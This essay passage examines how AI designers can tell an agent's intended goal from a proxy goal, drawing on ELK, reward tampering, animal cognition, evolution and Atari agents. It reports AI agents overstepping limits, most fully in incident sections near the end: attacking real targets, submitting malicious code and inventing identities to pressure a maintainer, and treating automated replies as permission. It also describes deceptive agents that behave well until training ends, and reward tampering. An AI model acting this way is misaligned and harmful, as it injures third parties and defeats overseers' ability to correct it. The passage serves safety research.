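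Philosophers have long disputed a harder case, the relation between mental states and brain states. On a common view, a person's mental state cannot change without some change in the brain. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argued that Woodward's theory then implies that mental states have no influence on anything the brain state causes, since nobody can change the mental state while holding the brain state fixed. Woodward replied that the brain state need not be held fixed, because definitions and metaphysical necessities limit which variables can count as rival causes. Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, thinks this reply gives up too much, since an experiment that changes two things at once cannot show which one caused the effect, whatever the experimenter assumes about how they are related.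 The debate continues in Gebharter and Sekatskaya's *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (2024).

Baetu's point also applies to tests of an agent. Most experiments in biology and medicine compare two groups that are alike apart from the intervention, so researchers don't have to hold every background variable constant. Designers can likewise run many copies of an agent in changed and unchanged environments. If the change always alters both a property and its sign, they learn that the agent responds to the change, but not which part of the change it responds to. Baetu's remedy is to learn more about the world, which here means finding out what else the change did.

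Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* places a requirement on abstract causes that suggests a partial remedy. Many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and temperature counts as a cause of something only if all or almost all of those arrangements have the same effect on it. Designers can similarly keep an abstract property constant and vary how the environment produces it. If an agent is supposed to want users to be satisfied, designers can test it with users who smile, users who write thank-you notes and users who stop complaining. An agent that works only for the users who smile has a proxy goal. The remedy is partial because designers have to recognize satisfaction by some sign in each case, so an agent that pursues whatever they would recognize as satisfaction passes every test.

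### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which the property and its sign can easily fail to match and nobody can score the result. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. The vault's sensors and moving parts can work together in complicated ways, and the designers do not know how to operate them all well enough to stop every thief. The system's central component is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve.

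Some of those action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might swap the diamond for a convincing fake or alter the camera. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal in every case, so the humans approve them all.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, such as additional cameras, perhaps including some that watch the others, but they do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors, and it seems needlessly dangerous to keep adding more to protect the diamond from one's own security system.

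The designers would rather ask the system what happened. If the predictor correctly forecasts what an altered camera will show, its internal calculations must reflect the alteration. So they add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

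To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a *Bayes net* to infer what is happening. A Bayes net is a network of variables with probabilities that describe how each depends on others. They assume that humans use one too, but with different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

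Training could then produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* computes the human's variables from the predictor's by finding where the diamond is and checking whether that location is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a human who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Designers' own judgement |
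|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Someone tampers clumsily | A diamond and obvious signs of tampering | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Someone tampers undetectably | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Training covers the first three rows, where the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. The last row is a separating environment because their answers differ. But a tester who hears "Yes" while the camera shows a diamond cannot tell whether the answer is true, as in the first row, or false, as in the last.

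If the designers label such a case anyway, they will label it "Yes", and training will count the truthful answer as a mistake. The human simulator would score perfectly however many human errors the labels contain, because it copies those errors.

A "No" would be more revealing, because a human simulator never gives that answer about a video that would convince a human. One proposal was therefore to reward reporters for more varied answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which came out of a contest for solutions, describes how this could fail. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the video. It will then occasionally say that the diamond is missing, regardless of whether it is.

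### Cases whose truth the designers know

Designers can also stage a theft themselves, so they know the right answer whatever the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection at length. In their version, a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool a second human who watches the video, and labels the case with what really happened.

Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software if they looked long enough. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the same false answer and is penalized in training, while the direct translator answers correctly.

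So staging works against that particular proxy. The trouble is that another proxy survives it, a reporter that imitates an exceptionally thorough observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It detects number 9 and every other trick that an operator could play. Yet it would still miss an attack that relied on some fact about transistors that no human knows, while the direct translator would report it. (Whether the system could carry out such an attack is a question about its skill, which a later section takes up.)

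Training with better-informed operators rules out more of the unwanted reporters, but not all of them. AI assistants might teach the operator enough new science to stage subtler attacks, and training would then penalize reporters that rely on the old science. But the predictor learned what it knows by *gradient descent*, the repeated small adjustment of a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and explaining that knowledge to a human might take far more computation than acquiring it did. Christiano and colleagues also consider letting humans adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond", so a human using it could forecast the video without knowing how to answer the question.

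Let $K$ be the set of cases in which the designers can establish the truth by any means, including by staging the outcome themselves. Suppose one reporter is always honest, while another answers truthfully in $K$ and elsewhere says whatever the designers would find convincing. Both get full marks on every test that the designers can mark correctly, because those tests use only cases in $K$. Staging more outcomes enlarges $K$ and can expose a proxy that had previously passed, but cases that nobody can check remain outside $K$.

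How worrying this is depends on which reporter training tends to produce. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know. They find it plausible at first sight that training would favour the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words. But they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, because they want a strategy that still works for systems much more capable than humans.

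Critics can fairly say that no real network reasons with a single, tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues answer that real networks probably do something similar some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks but fail on a simple one. That is a good reason to want a method that handles the simple case, but it does not make the human simulator likely. Their search for ways to favour the direct translator, some of which involve the model's internals, would be pointless if the outcome were already settled.

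### The box that displays a number

In the vault example, the designers run out of ways to check. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a case in which the designers have a perfect measure of what they want and still cannot use it to teach the agent their goal. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

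The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. The reward could be the number on the box (the distant reading) or the number the camera sees (the near reading). Both readings fit all past data exactly as long as nothing has come between the camera and the box.

An agent that could reach the camera could find out which reading is right. Say the box shows 0.4, and the agent holds up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. On the distant reading it should still receive 0.4, and on the near reading it should receive 1. It receives 1. The paper changed the sign without changing the property, so the result favours the reading that the designers did not intend.

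Perhaps the designers notice the paper and send a reward of 0 by hand. That refutes the idea that reward is whatever the camera sees, but a nearer reading remains, on which reward is whatever number arrives at the agent's input. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $b_t$ for the number on the box and $n_t$ for the number that arrives. Then the errors of the two readings over the agent's history are

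$$\sum_t (r_t-b_t)^2 \quad\text{(distant)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t (r_t-n_t)^2 \quad\text{(nearest)}.$$

The second sum is always zero because the reward is the number that arrives. The first is zero only if nobody has ever interfered. An agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that". The designers can be satisfied without sending a reward, but the agent never learns of those cases, so approval and reward cannot vary independently in its data.

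The argument needs several premises. The agent must be good enough at forming hypotheses to think of the near reading, and must weigh the costs and benefits of testing it. The test must be cheap. And the agent must not start out with a strong bias toward the distant reading. (Cohen and colleagues add premises about its ability to take control of its reward, which concern its skill.)

Whether the agent runs the test depends heavily on the bias. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and expects the box to show 0.4 at each of them. Holding up the paper takes one step away from its work, so it loses at most 0.4. If the near reading is correct, it can get 1 instead of 0.4 at each of the other 99 steps, a gain of 59.4. An agent that gives the near reading a 10% chance expects to gain about 5.9 from the test, so it runs the test. At a chance of one in a thousand, the expected gain is 0.06, less than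 the 0.4 it could lose, so it doesn't. The break-even chance is a little under 0.7%.

Some researchers object that trained systems may not be trying to get reward at all. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection. The CoinRun agents ran to the right, past the only thing that gave them reward, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that they had a theory of where reward comes from. The argument applies only to agents that form such theories and plan with them, not to agents that training has merely left with a set of habits.

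Design can also remove part of the problem. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend agents that judge possible futures by their current reward function, even if a different one would be in place by then. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, but it could still gain by tampering with the function's inputs, for example by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera.

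The box also hinders testing less than training. A tester in the room can see the paper, the camera and the number on the box. If the agent can reach the camera, its behaviour will show the tester which reading it acts on, even without a reward signal. But the tester cannot send a reward that is evidence for the distant reading and against the nearest one.

### What chimpanzees know about seeing

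Claims that no experiment could separate two explanations are older than these thought experiments, and psychologists have spent decades studying one such claim about chimpanzees. A chimpanzee may understand that others see things, or it may only track where their eyes point and what lies in the way, and have learned how animals behave when they have a clear line of gaze to food. A clear line of gaze is the observable sign of seeing, which is a latent property.

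In a well-known type of experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee takes food that a dominant one cannot see. According to a review in American Scientist of a book by the philosopher Robert Lurz, the low-ranking animal can do this without any idea of seeing, because it needs only to predict that the dominant one will not go for food to which it has no direct line of gaze. The same objection seems to apply to every experiment of this type, since a chimpanzee that understands seeing has to judge from visible cues who can see what, and a chimpanzee without that understanding could react to the cues directly. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, concluded that more experiments of the usual sort would not help.

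The problem has the same form as the choice between the near and distant readings of reward. *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* treats it as one instance of a general difficulty, which is whether a mental representation is about a distant thing or the nearer evidence for it.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had already proposed a way around it, which became known as the goggles test. An animal first learns from its own experience whether it can see through an unfamiliar object. It then watches someone else use an object that looks the same. The object's appearance doesn't reveal whether it is transparent, so the animal can predict the other's behaviour only from its own experience behind the object. Early results with chimpanzees were mixed. When begging for food, chimpanzees did not favour a person in a see-through mask over one in an opaque mask, but they did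 take account of see-through screens when stealing food from a competitor.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the goggles test with a false-belief test. They randomly assigned 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans) to two groups. An experimenter placed a white cloth barrier in front of each ape and moved food and other objects behind it for about five minutes, and again briefly on the day of the test. For one group the cloth was opaque, and for the other it was layers of mesh that an ape could see through at close range. The two barriers looked the same from a distance.

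Then every ape watched the same video. A person in an ape costume hides an object in one of two boxes while a man looks on. The man goes behind a barrier of the same appearance. The costumed figure moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches toward a point between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker records where the ape looks. An ape that thinks the man couldn't see through the barrier should expect him to search the first box, where he last saw the object. An ape that thinks he could see through it has no reason to expect him to search either. The researchers calculated

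$$\frac{\text{time on first box}-\text{time on second box}}{\text{time on first box}+\text{time on second box}}.$$

Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked at the first box longer than chance would predict ($p=0.019$), while those that had learned it was see-through did not ($p=0.42$). The difference between the groups was significant ($p=0.033$). Both groups had paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements, so the difference is not simply due to one group missing some of the events.

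The evidence is modest. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box during the six seconds, so these figures exclude them. The groups also did not differ in which box the apes looked at first ($p=0.46$). Still, not every animal passes the test. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* applied the same idea to dogs and found a negative result.

The result is a problem for the rule that sceptics had usually relied on, that animals expect others to search for an object where they last saw it. A rule about behaviour alone would have led both groups to the same expectation, because all the apes watched the same man do the same things and none had ever seen anyone else use such a barrier. The difference came from the apes' own past experience, which was not part of the scene. Povinelli and Vonk had been right about experiments that vary only what the animal observes, but a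 different kind of experiment made more progress in separating the explanations. Any claim that two explanations are inseparable depends on the experiments people have thought of so far.

It did not convince Henley and Povinelli (2020). In *Seeing Through <seeing through>*, they reconstruct the reasoning an ape would need and delete every step that mentions seeing. The remaining steps still produce the same expectation. The ape learns that the white cloth does not block the line between an animal and an object, remembers this when the cloth is farther away, and applies it to the man. Henley and Povinelli compare this to an empty picture frame that an ape sees first from the front and then edge-on. The ape would not need a concept of seeing to know that nothing stands between a man on one side and a banana on the other. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation like this is still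 possible.

But this explanation makes different predictions from the old rule. A mirror lets one animal see another without a direct line between them. Lurz, Krachun and colleagues (2017) used mirrors in this way in *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors*, and Kano and colleagues cite their findings as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation. A sceptic could extend the rule again to include reflected lines. Each extension makes the rule agree with an understanding of seeing in more situations. A rule that agreed with it in every situation would produce the same behaviour, and anyone who only wanted to predict what the chimpanzee will do could use either.

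## Goals that diverge only with new affordances or greater capability

In the vault example, a reporter that imitates a very thorough human observer gives the same answers as an honest one until the system is skilled enough to carry out a theft that no human would notice. Other pairs of goals lead to the same actions because the agent lacks an option that would make them differ.

An honest night guard and a dishonest one behave alike in front of a safe that neither can open. They would behave differently if someone gave them the combination or taught them to crack safes. The combination is an *affordance*, an action or resource that the environment makes available to the agent. Safe-cracking is a *capability*, something the agent can do with whatever the environment provides.

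In the notation used earlier, an affordance is part of the environment $E$, while a new capability enlarges $\Pi$, the set of policies that the agent can carry out. Adding either one can let a test distinguish two goals that it could not distinguish before. Testers can add an affordance by changing the environment, but a capability has to come from further training, better tools or more computing time.

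### Evolution and contraception

The best-known case of a new affordance making two goals diverge comes from evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies in later generations, but it produced people who want sex, love their children and care what others think, rather than people who aim to have as many descendants as possible. Before reliable contraception, sex often led to children, so wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour. Someone who wanted only descendants would have little use for contraceptives, except perhaps to space out births. People who want sex for its own sake, or who want only two children, use them widely.

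In the analogy, natural selection is the training algorithm, surviving descendants are the reward, and the desire for sex is the proxy. People who use contraception understand reproduction better than their ancestors did. This understanding has made them better at pursuing the proxy, but it has not made them adopt the goal that selection rewarded.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) give a second example in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Humans evolved to seek the approval of the people around them, and many now seek the approval of strangers across the world, through social media and other means their ancestors lacked. Ngo and colleagues suspect something similar could happen with AI systems. Many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training on a wide range of tasks could keep rewarding acquisition until it becomes a goal in itself.

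The two evolutionary goals differed long before contraception, because people had sex during pregnancy and after menopause, when it cannot lead to conception. Such sex may have had other benefits, such as a stronger bond between parents, so it is not clean evidence of a proxy. These cases reduced the number of descendants only slightly, so selection against the desire behind them was weak. They resemble the rare distinguishing levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work, which did too little to correct the agent during training.

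Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, objects that evolution differs from training in relevant ways. Natural selection shapes a person's behaviour indirectly, by changing genes. The genes build a brain with certain innate rewards, and the brain then learns what to want over a lifetime. Gradient descent repeatedly and directly adjusts the network that acts, based on what that network did. On this view, learning within one lifetime is the closer parallel to training, and people commonly come to want the things that rewarded them as they grew up.

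Pope also disputes that contraception is a case of misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent learned in one environment and then acted in another, whereas people who use contraception learned what they want in a world that already had contraceptives. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two agents trained by the same algorithm in different environments, and it would be odd if they turned out the same.

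Both points weaken the analogy as a forecast. If evolution's control over what people want is so much cruder than gradient descent's control over a network, the human case is weak evidence about how often training will produce proxies. Designers, unlike selection, can also think of the new option beforehand and include it in training. But gradient descent can still produce proxies. It adjusted the CoinRun agents directly, and they still learned to run to the right. A defender of the analogy can add that selection shaped people's innate rewards, and that these rewards stayed roughly the same while the environment changed.

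### Plans that are too long for the agent

For capability, suppose that an agent has one job to do. If it does the job honestly, which takes fewer than 20 steps, it scores 1. If it tampers with the record of its score it gets 10, but tampering takes a plan of 50 steps, and none of them pays anything before the last. The intended goal is to get the job done, so tampering is worth nothing. The proxy is to get a high score. If the agent considers every plan of up to $h$ steps, with $h$ at least 20, the best plan is worth

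$$V_{\text{intended}}(h)=1,\qquad V_{\text{proxy}}(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h<50,\\ 10 & \text{if } h\ge 50.\end{cases}$$

Suppose tampering requires a 50-step plan. An agent that plans 20 steps ahead works honestly under either goal, while one that plans 60 steps ahead works honestly under the intended goal but tampers under the proxy. Both agents are in the same environment, which contains the means of tampering. As long as tampering still takes 50 steps, no other change a tester makes will get the 20-step agent to reveal which goal it has.

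Real agents rarely have a sharp limit of this kind. They are more likely to go wrong somewhere along the way. Suppose each step of the plan succeeds with probability $p$, a single failure leaves the agent with nothing, and the agent judges its own reliability correctly. Under the proxy, tampering then beats honest work when

$$10\,p^{50}>1,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>10^{-1/50}\approx 0.955.$$

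At 95% reliability per step, tampering is worth about 0.77, so the agent works honestly. If reliability rises to 97%, which could pass for a routine improvement, tampering is worth about 2.18, so the agent tampers.

Testers who know the plan can get around the problem by carrying out the first 40 steps themselves. The agent then starts ten steps from the end, where even an agent limited to 20-step plans would tamper if it had the proxy goal. In effect, the testers replace the missing capability with an affordance. But they have to think of the plan first, and they may not be able to if it is beyond the agent's current ability.

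Shah and colleagues observed a simple version of this divergence in a running system. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees in a grid world where trees grew back faster the more of them were standing. It learned continually, and nobody reset the environment. At first it was so clumsy that it rarely felled a tree, and the grid usually held ten. Every improvement in chopping earned more reward and served both goals, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once the agent became good enough for the difference to matter, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the environment. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave scarce trees alone. In a variant where a bare grid stayed bare, it drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

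Ngo and colleagues explain why a more capable agent can do worse. An agent may have one part that predicts the results of its actions and another that rates those results. If the ratings are systematically wrong, better predictions make the agent more effective at getting the wrong results. They cite a related finding that when the examples in a prompt have false labels, smaller language models commonly ignore the labels, while larger ones can detect the pattern and produce more falsehoods.

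Greater capability can also make an agent with the wrong goal behave well again during training. Ngo and colleagues compare two agents that have the same wrong goal and know they are in training. One considers only its immediate reward, so it pursues that goal immediately and training corrects it. The other plans past the end of training. It behaves as the designers want until training ends, because a correction would change its goal, and then pursues the wrong goal.

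In the example, an agent with the proxy may therefore work honestly when it plans 20 steps ahead, tamper when it plans 60, and work honestly again once it can foresee that its designers would retrain it if it tampered. Its behavior reveals the proxy only in the second case.

Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical advanced systems that differ in this way, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. A1 performs its task as its designers intended. A2 has some other goal and knows that its designers may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically throughout training, even if the reward is entirely correct, so inductive bias again decides which one training produces. They do not claim that A2 is the likelier result.

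Shah and colleagues also tell a story of how such a system could arise. A company trains a model to write changes to software, and programmers click "merge" on the changes they accept. The model learns to pursue the clicks, and for a long time the best way to get them is to write useful code. The model has had internet access since its training began, and as it reads, it learns what it is and who runs it. Eventually it becomes skilled enough to break into other computers without its overseers noticing, steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

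### Conditions that testers cannot always supply

Some affordances are dangerous to grant even in a test. The most direct way to find out whether a trading agent would manipulate a market is to let it trade in a real one, but that is already a small deployment. A simulated market is safer, though the agent may infer from the lack of danger that the market isn't real.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software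 project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that several cases had come close to causing it.

Testers do not always know which affordances they have granted, either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet.

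A missing capability is harder to supply, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers can test the current model on a shortened plan, but further training will produce the next model, which may have a different goal. Pope's point about ancestral and modern people applies here too. Developers can also look for skills the current model has but does not normally use. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well.

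Capability can also grow without new training. Standard evaluations cap how much computation an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. A model that passed its tests might therefore gain the skill to act on a proxy goal because a customer pays for a longer run. Testers who can afford it can guard against this by allowing at least as much computation as any customer will.

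Other plans take longer than the test. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stated in May 2026 that METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was "at least 16 hours". So for the most capable models, testers had a lower limit on the time horizon but no reliable upper limit. In the worked example, that is like not knowing whether $h$ is 20 or 60, when honest work is evidence about the agent's goal only if $h$ is at least 50.

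According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it allowed wider internal use of the same model as an agent. Anthropic later acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours had appeared only after the review, in monitored use, and that long runs on a network were hard to test in a short time. A 24-hour review cannot cover a plan that takes an agent a week to carry out, which is one reason the institute favours widening access in stages.

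### The boundary moves

These obstacles can shift quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into the network. Two OpenAI models then did so in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the conditions favoured the attackers, because nobody responded during the intrusion and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

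A proxy goal might be distinguishable from the intended goal only in an agent that can break into a well-defended network. Testing GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy could reveal such a proxy, but testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed nothing about it. New capabilities therefore make new tests possible, and they can arrive sooner than testers expect, as AISI's prediction shows.

Simulation can supply affordances that are too dangerous to grant in reality. AISI drew on earlier incidents to test whether OpenAI's models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. Everything the models could reach was simulated. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5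 in none. AISI's summary also describes such activity as more frequent with GPT-6 Astra than with earlier OpenAI models.

In July, AISI caught this kind of attack by accident on the live internet. By the end of September, it could stage the attack safely and count how often it happened. That helps with the next model, but it came too late to protect the people the agents targeted in July.

### Which goal led to the attacks

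An agent meant to "solve the challenge using only the test network" might instead have the proxy goal "solve the challenge by any route". On a sealed network, both goals lead it to attack only the test network. An open internet connection can make them lead to different behavior, but only if an outside route looks better than the inside one. The goals differ most when the agent believes it can't solve the challenge within the intended scope, as a misconfigured prompt wrongly led it to believe in a number of the July runs. The prompt doesn't explain every case, because AISI found that in some runs the agent went outside even though it had the instructions for the intended solution. Greater capability could hide this proxy, because an agent skilled enough to solve the challenge easily from the inside might never look outside.

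The July runs show that these agents took harmful action against real people under these conditions, but they show less about why. According to OpenAI, AISI judged GPT-5.6 Sol by what it did, and counted its actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the test network and the task did not require them, although the model was trying to complete the task. An agent with the intended goal might have done the same if it believed that everything within reach was part of the exercise, and AISI could not determine how far the agents believed this.

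AISI then tested that explanation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, so AISI gave this model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. The model agreed that an attack would be harmful but went ahead anyway. In its reasoning, it mistook real targets for simulated ones but never simulated targets for real ones. Honest confusion should produce some errors in each direction, so this pattern is evidence against a simple misunderstanding, provided that enough of the trials left room for the second kind of error.

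Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes a further experiment in which Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript and let several models continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Since the conditions were similar, most of the gap must come from differences between the models. They could differ in their goals, in how readily they dismiss evidence that a target is real, or in their estimates of an attack's chance of success.

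Suppose Mythos 5 does have a proxy goal. The goal might be to solve the challenge by any route, get a high score from whoever grades the run, or finish any plan the model has begun. All three goals lead to the same attack. To tell them apart, AISI would need other environments, such as one where the agent learns halfway through its attack that someone else has already solved the challenge.

The percentages from the simulation also mix inclination with skill, because

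$$P(\text{completed attack})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

A difference in skill alone could explain the reported completion rates, even if both models were equally inclined to attack. If both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 97%, they would complete attacks in 6.3% and 29.1% of runs, almost exactly the reported figures. These attempt and success rates are invented, and AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often in general, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

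GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did, Help Net Security reports. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to put only the listed, local parts of the environment in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack. An agent that cared about permission would ask for it, but so would one that had learned that graders forgive whatever an agent has asked about. According to AISI, the main limitation of these results is instead that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response.

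## Factors that nobody thought to vary

Designers may never run the test that would reveal a proxy goal because nobody has thought of it, even when they have a suitable simulator, a way to score the result and an agent skilled enough to act on the proxy. In the earlier table of goal pairs, such a proxy counts as separable but not yet tested.

If a proxy goal can be exposed only by varying a factor that nobody has thought of, it looks to the designers the same as one that no test can expose. An agent that behaves as intended under every combination of the factors they have thought of passes every test they can think of, and a larger budget only lets them test more of those combinations. But the problem disappears once someone names the missing factor. A tester who asks "What if the opponent stopped moving?" may be able to find the answer the same day, whereas a tester who fully understands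 the problem of the guarded diamond still can't tell whether the diamond is there.

### The opponent's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The agent controls the right paddle and a simple program controls the left one. Pong is part of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games released in 2013 that became the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning. Agents had been beating the program for about a decade when *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found that agents trained on the game were following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball.

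Researchers found a proxy goal by accident while building agents whose decisions a person can read. Such an agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as vertical distance, and chooses its action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree for Pong depended on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then found that the opponent's program makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that keeps level with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball. They suggest that the paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

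To confirm the finding, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. The usual diagnostics had not predicted this. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that played for the right reasons.

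In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a second change to Pong, a "lazy enemy" that stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. A game goes to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. Agents trained on the original game with PPO, a common algorithm, averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. The altered game was winnable, since agents trained on it averaged 18.1. A handful of human players lost heavily in both versions, but they did no worse in the altered game (−12.2) than in the original (−13.7).

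Making the change took some investigation but no new technology. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers altered the game's memory while it ran. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in memory cells 21 and 50. Only writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step. Other researchers had published a partial map of the games' memory in 2019, so the test had been possible for years.

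The problem was also easy to fix. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that their readable agent could use, and the agent then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

We can describe these agents as having the wrong goal, or as having the right goal, to return the ball, but judging the ball's position by the wrong object. Both descriptions predict the same failures in these tests, so the difference doesn't matter under a behavioural definition of goals.

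The ten-year delay is also weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers normally trained and tested agents on the same unaltered game, so few were looking for a hidden factor. The delay would be more worrying if many people had searched for one in Pong and missed this one.

### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the search to 17 Atari games. They mostly chose changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder, because an agent that fails at a harder game may lack the skill. To check this, they recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and the altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games.

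Agents from five of the six training methods scored between 5 and 20 at ordinary Pong but between −13 and −18 against the lazy enemy. Agents trained with IMPALA went from 9 to 6, a difference well within the margin of error. All the agents could see the opponent's paddle, so the correlation alone doesn't determine whether an agent comes to depend on the paddle.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With every car stopped, three of the six methods scored 0, although their agents had scored 27 to 33 in moving traffic. Agents trained with IMPALA, another of the six, improved slightly, from 33 to 35. IMPALA was less robust in other games, and lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people had also played. In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields three pixels to the right cut the score of one method, DQN, from 4,173 to 475.

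As with the change of contrast in CoinRun, some of these drops in score may reflect lost competence rather than a proxy goal. When the researchers coloured the player's character red in Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, perhaps because the agent no longer recognized its own character. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image coped well with changes of colour, but they still did badly after most changes to the gameplay.

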